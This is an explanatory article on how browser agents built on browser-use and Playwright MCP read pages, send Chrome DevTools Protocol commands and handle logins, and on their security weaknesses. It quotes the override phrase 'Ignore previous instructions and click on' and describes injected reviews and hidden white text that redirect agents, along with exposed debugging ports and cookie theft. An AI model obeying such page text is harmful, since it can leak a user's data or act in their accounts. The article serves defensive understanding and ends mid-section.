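# Browser agents built on browser-use and Playwright: how language models drive Chromium, and how secure their sessions are

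## What is a browser agent, and what is it built from?

A browser agent is a program in which a language model operates a web browser. The user states a task in ordinary language. The model reads the current page and chooses an action, such as clicking a link or typing into a box. Software carries out the action, and the model reads the changed page and chooses again, until it finishes the task or stops without finishing it. People use browser agents to collect data from websites, fill in forms, book travel, shop and test web applications. Two open-source projects provide much of the software. Browser-use is a Python library written for browser agents, and Playwright is Microsoft's website-testing library, which language models can now also operate.

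*The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) calls this a sense-plan-act loop and contrasts it with an ordinary chatbot, which only returns text. If a chatbot misreads a web page, it gives a bad answer, but a browser agent may press the wrong button in somebody's account.

### One task, step by step

Suppose Ana has ordered a desk lamp and asks an agent to look up the delivery date in her account at an online shop. The task involves four pieces of software. The language model, which usually runs on a provider's servers, receives text and returns text. The agent program repeatedly sends the model Ana's request with a list of available actions, then reads the reply. The driver library turns each requested action into commands that the browser accepts. The browser, a normal one such as Chrome, fetches pages and runs their scripts.

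The model's first reply is a request to open the shop's address, and the browser loads the page. What arrives from the shop's server is HTML, the markup language of the web, and from it the browser builds a tree of elements: a heading here, a list there, links inside the list. This tree is the Document Object Model, or DOM, and scripts on the page can go on changing it after the page has loaded. A full copy of it would be a great deal of text for a model to read, so the agent program sends an outline instead. In Playwright's format, the outline of the shop's front page might begin like this:

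```
- heading "Welcome back, Ana" [ref=e3]
- searchbox "Search products" [ref=e5]
- link "Your orders" [ref=e7]
```

The labels in square brackets are element references. The model outputs a command to click e7, the driver library finds that element and clicks it, and the browser follows the link. The model then receives a new outline, which includes a line for the desk lamp and a link marked "Track parcel". Another click opens a page with the words "Arriving Thursday". The model then outputs an answer for Ana and no further action, which ends the loop. Playwright's documentation shows the same cycle on a to-do list, where one call opens the page and the next types "Buy groceries" into the box labelled e5.

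Other agents work from screenshots, as *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out, but the cycle is the same. In both designs the model only requests actions and the agent program carries them out in the browser, which makes the program the natural place for a safety check. The model chooses each action based on a growing record of its instructions, the pages it has read and the actions it has taken, which *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the interaction history. Anything the model has read on one site can stay in this history after the browser moves to another.

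### Who makes the tools

Magnus Müller and Gregor Žunič published browser-use in November 2024. Both studied data science at ETH Zurich, according to Y Combinator's company profile, *Browser Use*. Their company, Browser Use, maintains the library under the permissive MIT licence and makes money by renting out browsers and ready-made agents.

The library has changed a good deal since then. It began as a layer on top of Playwright, but in August 2025 it replaced Playwright with the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), the message format that outside programs use to control Chromium. Sweeting's *Closer to the Metal* gives speed and finer control as the reasons. Earlier releases normally had the model choose from a fixed set of actions such as navigate, click and type. Since version 1.0, released on 10 November 2026, the model has instead written short pieces of Python, which the library runs against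 the browser before returning the output (Browser Use, *browser-use 1.0.8*, 2026). The model still works in a loop, but one turn can now include several clicks, so finding Ana's delivery date might take only one or two turns. Findings about browser-use from 2025 therefore concern a program built quite differently from today's.

Playwright was built for software testing. It drives Chromium (the open-source browser underneath Chrome and Edge), Firefox and WebKit (the engine of Safari) through one set of commands, so a developer can check a website in all of them. In March 2025 the Playwright team released Playwright MCP, which Willison (2025) described at the time in *microsoft/playwright-mcp* as a server wrapping Playwright. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a common format that lets applications running a language model call outside tools. Playwright MCP offers more than 70 browser tools,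 and an application such as Claude Code, Cursor or VS Code supplies the model and the loop.

The four parts therefore come from different places in the two designs:

| Part | browser-use 1.0.8 (November 2026) | Playwright MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BU 4.0 by default, or almost any other | Whichever model the connected application runs |
| Agent program | The browser-use library | The connected application |
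| Driver library | Helper functions and raw CDP messages | Playwright, behind the MCP server |
| Browser | A rented cloud browser by default, or a local Chrome, Chromium or Edge | Google Chrome by default, or Edge, Firefox or WebKit |

All of these browsers can run headless, meaning without a visible window. A headless browser loads pages, runs scripts and keeps cookies like any other, which suits servers that have no screen. Playwright MCP opens a window unless the developer adds the `--headless` option. browser-use runs a new local browser headless if the machine has no display.

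Consumer products run the same loop in the user's own browser, among whatever accounts are open there. Claude in Chrome works inside the user's existing Chrome, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* gallery includes an example in which the agent reads the user's calendar, looks through related email and books meeting rooms. Perplexity Comet and ChatGPT Atlas are whole browsers with the assistant in a side panel next to the page, as Wang and colleagues described them in June 2026. With browser-use or Playwright MCP, the developer chooses the browser and therefore which logins the agent can use. The difference is mostly one of defaults and habit, since the browser-use setting `Browser('chrome')` attaches the agent to the Chrome that the user already has open. We can therefore learn something about the loop in general from research on Comet or Atlas, but little about the safeguards of any particular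 library.

Adoption is easiest to measure for the hosted service. Browser Use counted 1.6 million agent runs on its cloud between 17 September and 16 October 2026, a median of 49,000 a day, excluding its own tests. About 95% of the runs finished and returned a result, but that doesn't mean they all succeeded. Customers turned on an automatic judge for 13,807 runs, and it passed 64% of them. That rate may not represent all runs, because customers chose which ones to judge and could set their own criteria. The company also lists two well-known general-purpose agents among its users, Hermes Agent, which drives browsers with Browser Use by default, and Manus, which built its browser automation on the library.

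There are only indirect measures of how many people use the open-source software. The browser-use repository had 118,097 stars (bookmarks by users of the code-hosting site GitHub) on 15 October 2026, up from the roughly 60,000 that Mudryi and colleagues reported in May 2025. In summer 2026, Socket's *browser-use* listing showed 13 million downloads a week for the library, and DepScope's *@playwright/mcp* listing showed about 6.7 million a week for Playwright MCP. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so the number of people behind these downloads is certainly far smaller, and nobody seems to know what it is.

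### What it means to be logged in

The shop's website showed Ana's name, although nobody typed a password during the task, because the browser sent it a cookie. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website gives a browser to keep and send back.

A browser's requests to a server are separate, and nothing in a basic request shows that it comes from someone who has already signed in. So when Ana signs in, the shop checks her password, opens a session record on its server, and sends her browser a cookie containing a long random string that points to that record. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request to the shop, and the server uses the string to find Ana's record and return her orders. These later requests don't need her password, or the six-digit code from her phone if the shop asked for one when she signed in.

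It follows that holding a session cookie amounts to being logged in. Anyone who copies Ana's cookie into another browser can usually see and do what Ana can, until the session expires or the shop cancels it. Some sites run further checks: Browser Use warns customers who copy their cookies to a cloud browser that they may have to sign in again. But the copying works often enough to be a product feature. Browser Use's *Changelog* announces that cloud agents can use the sessions, cookies and login states of a customer's local Chrome, and Playwright MCP keeps cookies from one session to the next by default. (Cookies are only part of what an agent's browser stores on disk or exports to a file.)

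### Origins and the same-origin policy

A browser that holds Ana's cookie for the shop may also hold one for her bank. If a script on one page could read any other page, a single malicious website could steal data from every account she was logged in to. Browsers prevent this with the same-origin policy, under which a script may read data only from its own origin.

An origin is the combination of three parts of a web address: the scheme (`http` or `https`), the host name and the port number, which is 80 for `http` and 443 for `https` unless the address gives another. All three must match. Wang and colleagues take `http://www.example.com/dir/page.html` as a starting point:

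- `http://www.example.com/dir/page2.html` has the same origin, since only the path differs.
- `https://www.example.com/dir/page.html` has a different one, because the scheme has changed and the port with it.
- `http://example.com/dir/page.html` is different too, for want of the `www`.

The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not people, so Ana can copy her account number from the bank's page and paste it into a form on another site. A browser agent is automatic, like a script, but it reads and types the way a person does, so the policy does not restrict it either. If the model reads an account number on one site and later types it into a form on another, the data has crossed between origins even though the browser enforced the policy correctly.

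Researchers disagree about whether the old rule is the right one to restore. Wang and colleagues want software to stop the agent and ask the user whenever data is about to move from one origin to another. Zverev and colleagues object that many legitimate tasks require this, such as collecting laptop specifications from several retailers into a note-taking app. They add that an agent can do plenty of harm within one origin, for instance by posting private account details in a public comment on the same site. This second objection seems hard to answer, because an origin identifies the server a page came from and is a poor guide to who wrote the page's text.

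### Text from strangers

In a prompt injection, a model follows text in the content it is reading as if it were an instruction from its user. This is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the page as text in one context, and no model separates the two with complete reliability. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to post a harmless comment in a GitHub discussion of a software bug. Someone has written "Ignore previous instructions and click on" in the discussion, followed by a link. If the model complies, it carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's. Researchers often call this *indirect* prompt injection because the attacker puts the text where the model will read it, without talking to the model directly.

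Ana's shop has many such places. The company that runs it wrote the menus and the order list, but customers wrote the reviews, and an advertiser may have filled the frame at the side. Zverev and colleagues illustrate the problem with a similar shop page, where an attacker has used a review of some earbuds to tell the agent to ignore its instructions and send an email. The user's saved card appears on the next line, and an ordinary agent gets both lines in the same outline. The attacker needed only an account that can post reviews, not access to the user's computer or the shop's servers.

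The user doesn't have to approve the agent's next action either. The AI Agent Index's *Browser Use* entry, an outside description from 2025, lists no decision for which the software required the user's consent. By November 2026, the company was offering its enterprise customers human approval of sensitive steps. Without that approval, the agent reads text written by strangers and then clicks while logged in as Ana.

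## How does the agent read a page and act on it?

Most of a page's HTML concerns layout, so a language model that reads it directly has to process a lot of irrelevant text. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) gives the example of a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that takes more than 100 lines of HTML, mostly nested containers and styling, with the label near the top and the error message near the bottom. The extra text raises the cost of almost every step, because the agent usually reads a page at each one and model providers charge by the token, a piece of text a few characters long. It also makes the model more likely to lose track of the element it needs.

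The agent's software therefore gives the model a shorter representation of the page. Playwright MCP sends an accessibility snapshot. For most of its history, browser-use sent a numbered list of the elements a user could click or type into. Some agents send screenshots.

### Accessibility snapshots

Browsers already keep a condensed version of every page for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. This accessibility tree gives each element a role (button, heading, text box), a name such as "Submit", and a state, such as whether a box is ticked. It omits most containers that only serve the layout. Website developers can add to the tree with ARIA attributes, which are HTML markings that can, for example, identify a plain coloured rectangle as a button. In Vardanyan's snapshot, the weight field shrinks from 100 lines to two, a heading and a text box.

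Playwright MCP writes this tree out as indented text, as in the outline of Ana's shop. The line `- button "Submit" [ref=e12]` gives a role, a name and an element reference. According to Playwright's *Snapshots* page (November 2026), every element in the tree gets a reference, including non-interactive ones such as headings and lists. An element inside an iframe, a page embedded in another page, gets a prefix for the frame, as in `f1e12`. The model can also describe an element, for example by its text, "Sign in", but the Playwright team recommends references because they identify exact elements in the snapshot the model was just given.

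Snapshots can still be long, since a busy shop page contains thousands of elements. `browser_find` searches the snapshot and returns only the matching lines with a little context, and `browser_snapshot` can return a single branch of the tree. Playwright's separate command-line tool saves the snapshot to a file and gives the agent a link to it. Vardanyan, who founded the browser-agent company FillApp, had a cheap second model pick out the relevant parts before the main model read the page. This cut the page text from about 10,000 tokens a step to between 500 and 1,000. The agent made 34% more tool calls because it sometimes had to ask for parts the cheap model had dropped, but the total cost of a long task still fell by about 57%.

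*The Impact of Element Ordering on LM Agent Performance* (2024) reports that shuffling the order of a page's elements lowered agents' performance about as much as deleting all the visible text. A snapshot keeps the page's own order, but an agent working only from pixels has to guess it.

### The numbered list in browser-use

The 0.x releases of browser-use, the last of which came out on 26 October 2026, concentrated on elements the model could act on. From August 2025 they combined three sources: the DOM, the accessibility tree, and a layout snapshot recording where and how Chromium had drawn each element. A copy of the source code on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, shows the three merged into one record per element. The library then worked through roughly these steps:

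1. It decided which elements were interactive. Links, buttons and form fields are interactive by their HTML tag. For other elements it looked for event listeners (scripts waiting for a click, for example) and ARIA properties.
2. It checked visibility, using each element's position and opacity.
3. It checked paint order, the order in which the browser draws things that overlap. If the browser had drawn a cookie banner over a "Buy" button, the library removed the button from the list.
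4. It numbered the remaining elements and wrote them out with their text and a few chosen attributes.

The paint-order check was on by default, although Browser Use's *All Parameters* page, in a version from May 2026, called it "slightly experimental".

A number such as 3 is enough for the model but not for the browser, so the library kept a fuller record behind each one. Sweeting lists its main fields:

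- The *target* is the separately controlled part of the browser that holds the element. One tab can contain several, because an iframe from another origin gets its own.
- The *frame* is the page or embedded page inside that target.
- The *backend node identifier* is Chromium's own number for the element.
- The *element index* is the number that the model sees.

The record also held the element's coordinates and some fallback descriptions, which helped the library find the element again if the page had shifted. When the model chose element 3, the library looked up its record and sent the click to the right frame.

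Sweeting presented proper support for iframes from other origins as a benefit of leaving Playwright, but the May 2026 documentation had it switched off by default, with a warning that it "may cause complexity". A shop's card-payment form is often in such an iframe, so it could be missing from the list under the default settings.

In version 1.0, the model writes Python and learns about a page mostly from what its code prints or captures. It can take a screenshot, or run a line of JavaScript that returns all the prices. There is also an "ultrafast" mode, in which the model acts on identifiers from the accessibility tree, much as it would with Playwright MCP.

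### Screenshots, and what each view misses

With a screenshot, the model gets roughly the same view of the page as a person and outputs coordinates. Of the three methods, only this one works on a canvas, an area that a script paints like a picture. Google Sheets, Figma and Canva draw most of their interface this way, and neither the DOM nor the accessibility tree contains the individual cells or shapes.

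Small, crowded targets are harder to click. In October 2025, Vardanyan watched ChatGPT Atlas spend several minutes failing to pick a day in a calendar whose cells were 24 pixels wide. Vision models change quickly, so this result may no longer hold. Some agents make the task easier by drawing a numbered box around each clickable element before taking the screenshot, so the model can output "5" instead of a position. This works until there are hundreds of boxes and the labels cover the page. Vardanyan also tried laying a chessboard grid over the screenshot, but abandoned it for much the same reason.

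Many agents combine text and images. Playwright's *Vision Mode* page gives the example of a gear icon that has no name in the snapshot. The model takes a screenshot, locates the gear, and clicks at x = 850, y = 45. The next snapshot shows the settings panel with its heading and text box labelled, so the model goes back to using references. The screenshot tool is always available in Playwright MCP, but the developer has to enable clicking by coordinates with `--caps=vision`.

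| View | How the model names an element | What it tends to miss | What it can include that a person doesn't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility snapshot | Reference, such as `e12` | Canvas drawings, unlabelled icons, custom controls without ARIA, which element covers which | Text off the screen, labels written for screen readers, text in the same colour as its background |
| browser-use 0.x list | Index, such as 3 | Canvas drawings and, by default, iframes from other origins | Text in the same colour as its background |
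| Screenshot | Coordinates | Anything outside the captured area, very small controls | Text too faint for a person to notice |

The last column matters for security. White text on a white background is invisible to a person but still appears in the accessibility tree, which records words and not colours. The visibility checks that Sweeting lists for browser-use do not include colour either. Vardanyan recounts that in 2025 Brave's security team used white text and HTML comments to pass instructions to Perplexity Comet that its user could not see. An accessibility snapshot would have left out the comments but kept the white text.

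A snapshot can also leave out text that is in the page's HTML. The HTML for the weight field contains the words "Your answer", which the form shows inside the empty box. The website's developers marked these words as hidden from screen readers, and they do not appear in Vardanyan's snapshot.

The quality of a snapshot depends on the website's accessibility work, which is often poor. Vardanyan found unlabelled buttons even in well-known form builders. TinyFish, a company that sells web agents, describes a bug report in which Playwright MCP gave references to elements behind an open dialog, so agents tried to click things they could not reach. I expect these problems to matter little on simple pages with decent labels.

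### The actions on offer

Playwright MCP gives the model a fixed set of tools. The core ones can open an address, go back, click, hover, drag, type, fill in a whole form, choose from a drop-down list, press a key, upload a file, switch tabs, answer a pop-up dialog and wait for text to appear. Others read the browser's error log and network requests. Two are much more general. `browser_evaluate` runs JavaScript on the page, and `browser_run_code_unsafe` runs Playwright code. Developers can enable more groups of tools, including one for reading and changing cookies.

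The agent had fewer actions in browser-use 0.x. Browser Use's *Available Tools* page lists `search`, `navigate`, `go_back`, `wait`, `click`, `input`, `upload_file`, `scroll`, `find_text` and `send_keys`, among others. An `extract` action pulled information out of a page.

Version 1.0 replaces this menu with a `python` tool, which runs code, and a `finish` tool, which delivers the result. The model's code can call helper functions such as `goto_url`, `click_at_xy`, `type_text`, `press_key`, `scroll`, `screenshot` and `http_get`, or send raw CDP messages to the browser. Browser Use had already moved its command-line tool to this design on 1 July 2026, arguing that the latest models do best when they have freedom. Cloudflare's *Browser agent* example, updated in October 2026, has a similar design in which the model writes JavaScript instead of choosing from fixed actions.

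The more freely a model can act, the harder its actions are to check. When an agent clicks an element by reference, the software can look up the element's label and block a click on "Delete" or "Refund" until the user confirms, as Vardanyan suggests. A click at coordinates such as x = 420, y = 310 comes with no label to check. Limiting the agent to a fixed set of actions helps only partly because, as Zverev and colleagues point out, the same `browser_click` may follow a link or delete an account.

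### One step on a login form

Suppose that Ana's session at the shop has expired, and the agent meets a login form. Without its styling, the HTML is short:

```html
<form action="/login" method="post">
  <h1>Sign in</h1>
  <label for="em">Email</label>
  <input id="em" type="email">
  <label for="pw">Password</label>
  <input id="pw" type="password">
  <button type="submit">Sign in</button>
</form>
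```

Playwright MCP turns it into a snapshot along these lines:

```
- heading "Sign in" [level=1] [ref=e3]
- text: Email
- textbox "Email" [ref=e4]
- text: Password
- textbox "Password" [ref=e5]
- button "Sign in" [ref=e6]
```

The form's address and the `id` attributes have gone. The model returns the name of a tool and its arguments, in a fixed structure that software can read. Here it makes two calls:

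```
browser_type { target: "e4", text: "ana@example.com" }
browser_type { target: "e5", text: "SHOP_PASSWORD", submit: true }
```

`SHOP_PASSWORD` is a secret placeholder, a stand-in name that Playwright MCP replaces with the real password as it types. For the first call, Playwright looks up `e4`, finds the email box and enters the address. For the second it fills in the password and submits the form, and the browser sends both values to the shop. Playwright then gives the page time to react, 500 milliseconds by default according to Playwright's *Configuration* page, and returns a new snapshot:

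```
- heading "Welcome back, Ana" [ref=e3]
- searchbox "Search products" [ref=e5]
- link "Your orders" [ref=e7]
```

The model can tell from the heading that the login worked. After a wrong password, it would have received the form again, perhaps with an extra line containing the error.

In browser-use 0.x, the same form would have reached the model as something like this:

```
[1]<input type=email /> Email
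[2]<input type=password /> Password
[3]<button type=submit /> Sign in
```

The model could return up to four actions at once, so a single reply could fill in box 1, fill in box 2 and click button 3. By default the reply also contained the model's verdict on its previous action, a note to remember and its next goal. With version 1.0, the model might look at a screenshot and write:

```python
click_at_xy(420, 310)
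type_text("ana@example.com")
press_key("Tab")
type_secret("shop_password")
press_key("Enter")
```

### Where the page sits in the prompt

Each time the agent program calls the model, it assembles a prompt from several pieces. In Ana's case they come from quite different people:

| Part of the prompt | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| System prompt: the model's role, its rules and the form of its replies | The developers of the agent program |
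| Descriptions of the tools | The developers of browser-use or Playwright MCP |
| Task: find the delivery date of my desk lamp | Ana |
| Earlier actions and their results | The model, and every website visited so far |
| Current page | The shop, its reviewers and its advertisers |

Browser-use supplies its own system prompt, which a developer can extend or replace. With Playwright MCP, the connected application writes the system prompt, and each snapshot arrives as the result of a tool call. In the model's input, a stranger's review may be only a few hundred words from Ana's instructions. Applications label the parts of that input to help the model tell her request from a tool's output, but the labels don't rule out prompt injection.

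If every snapshot takes 10,000 tokens and the application keeps them all, the history exceeds 200,000 tokens after 20 actions. Vardanyan kept only the latest snapshot and replaced older steps with short notes that the model wrote as it went, a technique the paper credits to browser-use. After 15 actions, the full history had passed 43,000 tokens, while the compressed one stayed at about 12,600. The notes also let the agent carry an order number from one tab to another after the first page has left the prompt, but they can carry a false statement in the same way.

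### How often does it work?

According to Browser Use's own AI judge, the company's hosted agent, V4, completed 98% of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that runs on 136 live websites. People grade the verified results on the benchmark's official leaderboard, so the 98% is not comparable with them. A developer running the library on a laptop may also do worse, because the hosted product's browsers solve CAPTCHAs and avoid bot detection.

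Scores fall on harder tasks. The hosted agent scored 78% on BU Bench V1, a set of 100 tasks that the company chose from four other benchmarks for their difficulty. These two scores and the 64% pass rate among judged customer runs measure different tasks by different standards, so none of them is a general success rate for browser agents.

A more useful comparison for choosing a tool comes from a test of 14 October 2026, described in Browser Use's *browser-harness 0.1.14* documentation. The company gave one coding agent, Codex with the model GPT-6 Luna, 100 tasks from its newer benchmark and four different ways to control a browser. The model, the cloud browser and the judge stayed the same. None of the other three tools scored measurably better or worse than Browser Harness, the company's own tool and the basis of browser-use 1.0. The amount of text the model had to read differed a great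 deal:

| Tool | Median input tokens per task |
|---|---|
| Browser Harness | 2.1 million |
| agent-browser | 3.3 million |
| Playwright MCP | 4.4 million |
| Chrome DevTools MCP | 6.7 million |

So on these tasks the choice of tool affected the cost much more than the result. But 100 tasks are too few to reliably detect a difference of a few percentage points, and Browser Use was testing its own product on its own benchmark. Independent figures for browser-use are harder to find. Princeton's HAL leaderboard has results for it on two benchmarks, but the newest models in those results are from August 2025.

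Older articles often quote a score of 89.1% for browser-use on 586 tasks from WebVoyager, another live-website benchmark. That was the highest score in a table Mudryi and colleagues compiled in May 2025, just ahead of OpenAI's Operator at 87%. The library used Playwright and older models then, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

### How steps go wrong

In the login example, `e5` was the password box on the first page and the search box on the second. Playwright guarantees only that a reference is unique within a single snapshot and valid until the page changes. If the model uses a reference that no longer exists, the tool returns an error and suggests taking a new snapshot, so the agent loses little more than a step. A reused reference is worse because the agent may act on the wrong element. Vardanyan describes a "Cancel" button with reference 10 that is replaced by a "Delete"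 button with the same number. FillApp's agent therefore adds a version number to each reference, so `1:10` means element 10 in the first snapshot, and the software rejects the click if the page has since changed.

Pages also change without any action from the agent, as search results load gradually, carousels turn and scripts run every few seconds. Until August 2025, as Sweeting explains, browser-use updated its record of the page only between actions. It then began listening for browser events as well. How long to wait is still partly a guess. If the shop's search takes three seconds and the software waits half a second, the model may receive an empty list and infer that the shop doesn't sell desk lamps. Both Playwright MCP and browser-use 0.x provide a wait action, but the model has to identify when it is needed.

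Grouping actions saves time but makes this problem worse. On a form with 28 fields, Vardanyan's agent needed 10 tool calls instead of 38 when it could group its actions, and finished in 105 seconds instead of 245. But the later actions in a group are based on how the page looked before the first one, so browser-use 0.x abandoned the rest of a group as soon as the page changed. In version 1.0, the model's code can click five times in a row, and unless the code checks the page between clicks, the model gets the result only after the last one.

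The later 0.x releases of browser-use could replay a saved run without calling the model at each step. The replay stopped at the first step that no longer matched the page, but it didn't undo the earlier steps. Before trying again, the user had to check whether it had already submitted a form.

Finally, an agent can report success when it has failed. The model determines when the task is finished, and it may miss an error message or mistake a "Thank you" page for a confirmed order. The surrounding software can also report the wrong result. In 2026, Browser Use fixed a bug that sometimes marked runs as successful when they had hit the limit on output length.

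Version 1.0 adds a check, on by default, after each run in which the agent took at least one step. Browser Use sends the model one more request, with a record of the run, the final page and usually the last few screenshots, and asks whether the agent completed the task. The reply includes a reason for any failure and a flag for suspected prompt injection. This should catch many careless mistakes, but the model is checking its own work, so it may well misread the page in the same way again.

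## How do commands reach the browser, and who else can send them?

The model's request to click "Your orders" has to become a mouse click inside Chromium. The route depends on the design:

```
Playwright MCP                  application → MCP server with Playwright (Node.js) → Chromium
browser-use until August 2025   Python → Playwright (Node.js) → Chromium
browser-use since August 2025   Python → Chromium
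```

Playwright's core needs Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. A developer who uses Playwright from Python therefore has a Node.js process running as well.

### One click, two routes

With Playwright MCP, the click on Ana's order link goes through these steps:

1. The application puts the tool's name and the element reference, `browser_click` and `e7`, into an MCP message and sends it to the server. Normally the application has started the server itself, and the two exchange text over standard input and output, a private channel between a program and the one that launched it.
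2. The server finds the element behind `e7` and passes it to Playwright, which runs in the same Node.js process.
3. Playwright scrolls the link into view and picks a point inside it. If the link isn't ready, Playwright keeps trying for up to five seconds by default.
4. Playwright sends Chromium the CDP messages for a mouse click at that point.
5. Chromium delivers the click to the page, which follows the link.

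A CDP message is a short piece of JSON. This one presses the left mouse button:

```json
{
  "id": 41,
  "sessionId": "8A2F",
  "method": "Input.dispatchMouseEvent",
  "params": { "type": "mousePressed", "x": 420, "y": 310,
              "button": "left", "clickCount": 1 }
}
```

A second message with the type `mouseReleased` completes the click. Chromium includes each request's `id` in its reply, so the client can have many requests pending at once.

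Browser-use sends these messages directly from Python over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open and carries messages both ways. This shorter route works only with Chromium and browsers based on it.

### Finding the right frame

Suppose Ana asks the agent to buy a second lamp, and the shop's card form is in an iframe from a payment company. Chromium runs the iframe and the shop's page in separate processes so that neither can read the other's memory, and the iframe is therefore a separate target.

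A client has to attach to that target before it can click there. The command `Target.attachToTarget` takes the target's identifier and returns a session identifier, according to the Chrome DevTools Protocol's *Target Domain* page. The client includes the session identifier in later messages, as in the `sessionId` line above. (A CDP session is a connection between one client and one target, not a login session.) A client can also ask Chromium to attach it to new child frames automatically, as Google explains in its guide for browser extensions.

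A command must go to the right session because Chromium numbers elements separately in each process that draws pages. Element 57 might be a menu in the shop's page and the "Pay" button in the payment iframe.

A frame's target can change while the agent is working. According to Chromium's developer documentation, this may happen when the frame navigates into or out of its parent's process. If a page from the shop replaces the card form, the payment frame may move into the shop's process, and a client with an old record would send commands to the wrong target. Playwright keeps track of these changes and gives developers a simple page object to work with. When browser-use stopped using Playwright, it had to track them itself.

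### Why browser-use left Playwright

The company's first complaint was about speed. Building the list of elements took thousands of CDP calls, and each one went from Python through Node.js to the browser and back. If going through Node.js took an extra millisecond per call, 3,000 calls made one after another would add three seconds to a step.

Reliability was the other complaint. Sweeting describes three processes (the browser, Playwright's Node.js relay and the Python program) that each kept its own record of the open tabs, and these records fell out of sync. Some failures left the system stuck. After a tab crashed, for instance, the relay could wait forever for a reply from the browser, while the browser needed a command that only the Python program could send. The only remedy was to kill the relay and reconnect.

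Sweeting says that such cases occurred only about 1% of the time and on slow networks. But agents take many steps, and if 1% of steps hung, about 18% of 20-step tasks would hang at least once. Other problems were more predictable. Full-page screenshots crashed Playwright on pages taller than about 16,000 pixels, and pop-up dialogs and file transfers with remote browsers also caused trouble.

After leaving Playwright, Browser Use had to rebuild much of what it had relied on. It wrote `cdp-use`, a Python library that provides a typed command for everything in CDP's specification and adds no other logic. The company then built its own code on top of the library to manage targets and sessions, along with a set of "watchdogs" that react to browser events. One detects downloads, whether a click or a script started them, and another detects crashed tabs. Sweeting counts at least ten ways a Chrome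 tab can crash and says Playwright handles about half of them well, but browser-use now had to handle them all itself.

Sweeting's account includes no timings or failure rates from before and after the change, so it is hard to know how much it improved the library. The account also covers only one company's workload and Playwright's Python version. Playwright MCP has no Python process between the server and Playwright, so the argument about the extra hop does not apply to it. Playwright MCP also did not do measurably worse in Browser Use's October 2026 test.

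The two libraries can still share a browser. In an example from Browser Use's documentation, both connect to one Chrome, Playwright fills in a form, and the browser-use agent carries on from there. This works because Chromium allows several clients to attach to the same target at once. An attacker's client could attach in the same way, without disconnecting the agent.

### An open port is a way in

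Neither library in that example needs a password. The program starts Chrome with the switch `--remote-debugging-port=9222`, requests `http://localhost:9222/json/version` to check whether the browser is ready, and connects. `localhost`, or 127.0.0.1, is the address a machine uses for itself. Other machines cannot reach a port that listens only there, but other programs on the same machine can. In the example, those programs would find little of value, because Chrome starts with a new, temporary profile and no logins.

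The risk is greater when the browser is logged in to the user's accounts. According to *Return of the Cookie Monster* (Gomez, 2026), a CDP client can see the open tabs, run scripts in them, take screenshots, read cookies, and open pages as the user, sometimes in a background tab. The attacker doesn't have to copy the cookies to another computer. Even if a site ties its cookies to one device, the attacker can do everything in the browser on that device.

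Restrictions elsewhere in a program don't help unless they also cover CDP. Vitest, a tool for testing web software, has settings that stop remote clients from writing files or running code. But it also forwarded raw CDP messages, and the settings did not apply to them, so a client could use CDP to do either (Positive Technologies, *PT-2026-49576 · Npm · @Vitest/Browser+1*, 2026). The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

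The danger grows when other machines can reach the port. A server that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections from every network its machine is on. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, ran its agent's browser in a sandbox, but the relay that carried CDP messages to the browser listened on 0.0.0.0. Anyone who could reach the relay could control the browser, even if the sandbox confined the browser well enough. OSV's *CVE-2026-43581* (2026) gives this flaw a severity of 9.0. The developers fixed it in version 2026.4.10.

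A program that launches Chrome itself can avoid opening a debugging port. The switch `--remote-debugging-pipe` makes Chrome take commands from that program through a pipe, so other programs have no port to connect to.

Hosted browsers are reachable over the internet, so they need access control. Upstash, which rents out cloud machines with Chromium installed, puts an access token in the CDP address. Playwright can connect using only that address, and so can anyone else who has it. Upstash tells customers to treat the address as a secret, but this is easy to forget because it looks like a link. Developers paste links into bug reports, and programs write them to log files. Playwright MCP's `--cdp-header` option can send a token separately from the address, if the provider supports this.

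### Chrome's limit on debugging the everyday profile

In 2024, Chrome began to protect stored cookies with encryption tied to the Chrome application, which made them harder for malicious programs to read from disk. Some attackers then started Chrome with remote debugging and got the cookies through the browser instead. In response, *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* (Harris, 2025) announced on 17 March 2025 that Chrome would ignore `--remote-debugging-port` and `--remote-debugging-pipe` from version 136 when used with its default data directory.

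Developers who want remote debugging must now specify another directory with `--user-data-dir`. Chrome encrypts the data there with a different key, so the new directory doesn't give access to the old cookies. Chrome for Testing, a separate edition for automation, still follows the earlier rules.

The new rule broke scripts that launched an agent on the user's everyday profile. Ana now has to sign in to the shop again in a profile made for the agent. This is a nuisance, but it limits the agent to the accounts she adds.

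Google later added an official way for agents to use the everyday profile. From Chrome 144 onwards, its agent tool, Chrome DevTools MCP, can attach to a Chrome that is already running. Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) describes the safeguards. The user first has to enable remote debugging on a settings page. Chrome then shows a dialog each time the tool requests a connection, and displays a banner while the connection lasts. The user can therefore refuse an unexpected connection. But one click on "Allow" approves the whole connection, so the agent can then work in any account that is open in the browser.

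Chrome's rule does little to stop malicious software already running on the computer from stealing browser data. Gomez demonstrated in August 2026 that such software can switch on CDP inside a running Chrome or Edge on Windows, without restarting the browser or using the debugging switches. The software then has access to the user's everyday profile, including its logins. The method depends on internal details that can change with each browser update, so the rule does make the theft harder.

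### CVE-2025-9611: how a web page could call Playwright MCP

Playwright MCP can also run as a web server. A developer starts it with `--port 8931`, and applications send their tool calls to `http://localhost:8931/mcp`. The Playwright team suggests this when, for example, the application has no access to a display for the browser window. The server replaces the private channel with a port that any program on the machine can reach, including a web browser, which sends requests on behalf of the pages it has open.

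Usually the same-origin policy protects the server. A page from another origin cannot read the server's replies, and the browser asks for the server's permission before it sends the kind of request that MCP uses. DNS rebinding gets around this. DNS, the domain name system, translates names such as `example.com` into numeric addresses, and whoever owns a name controls the answers. van Ieperen (2026), in *Local Network Access Standard*, sets out the general attack. Applied to Playwright MCP, it works like this:

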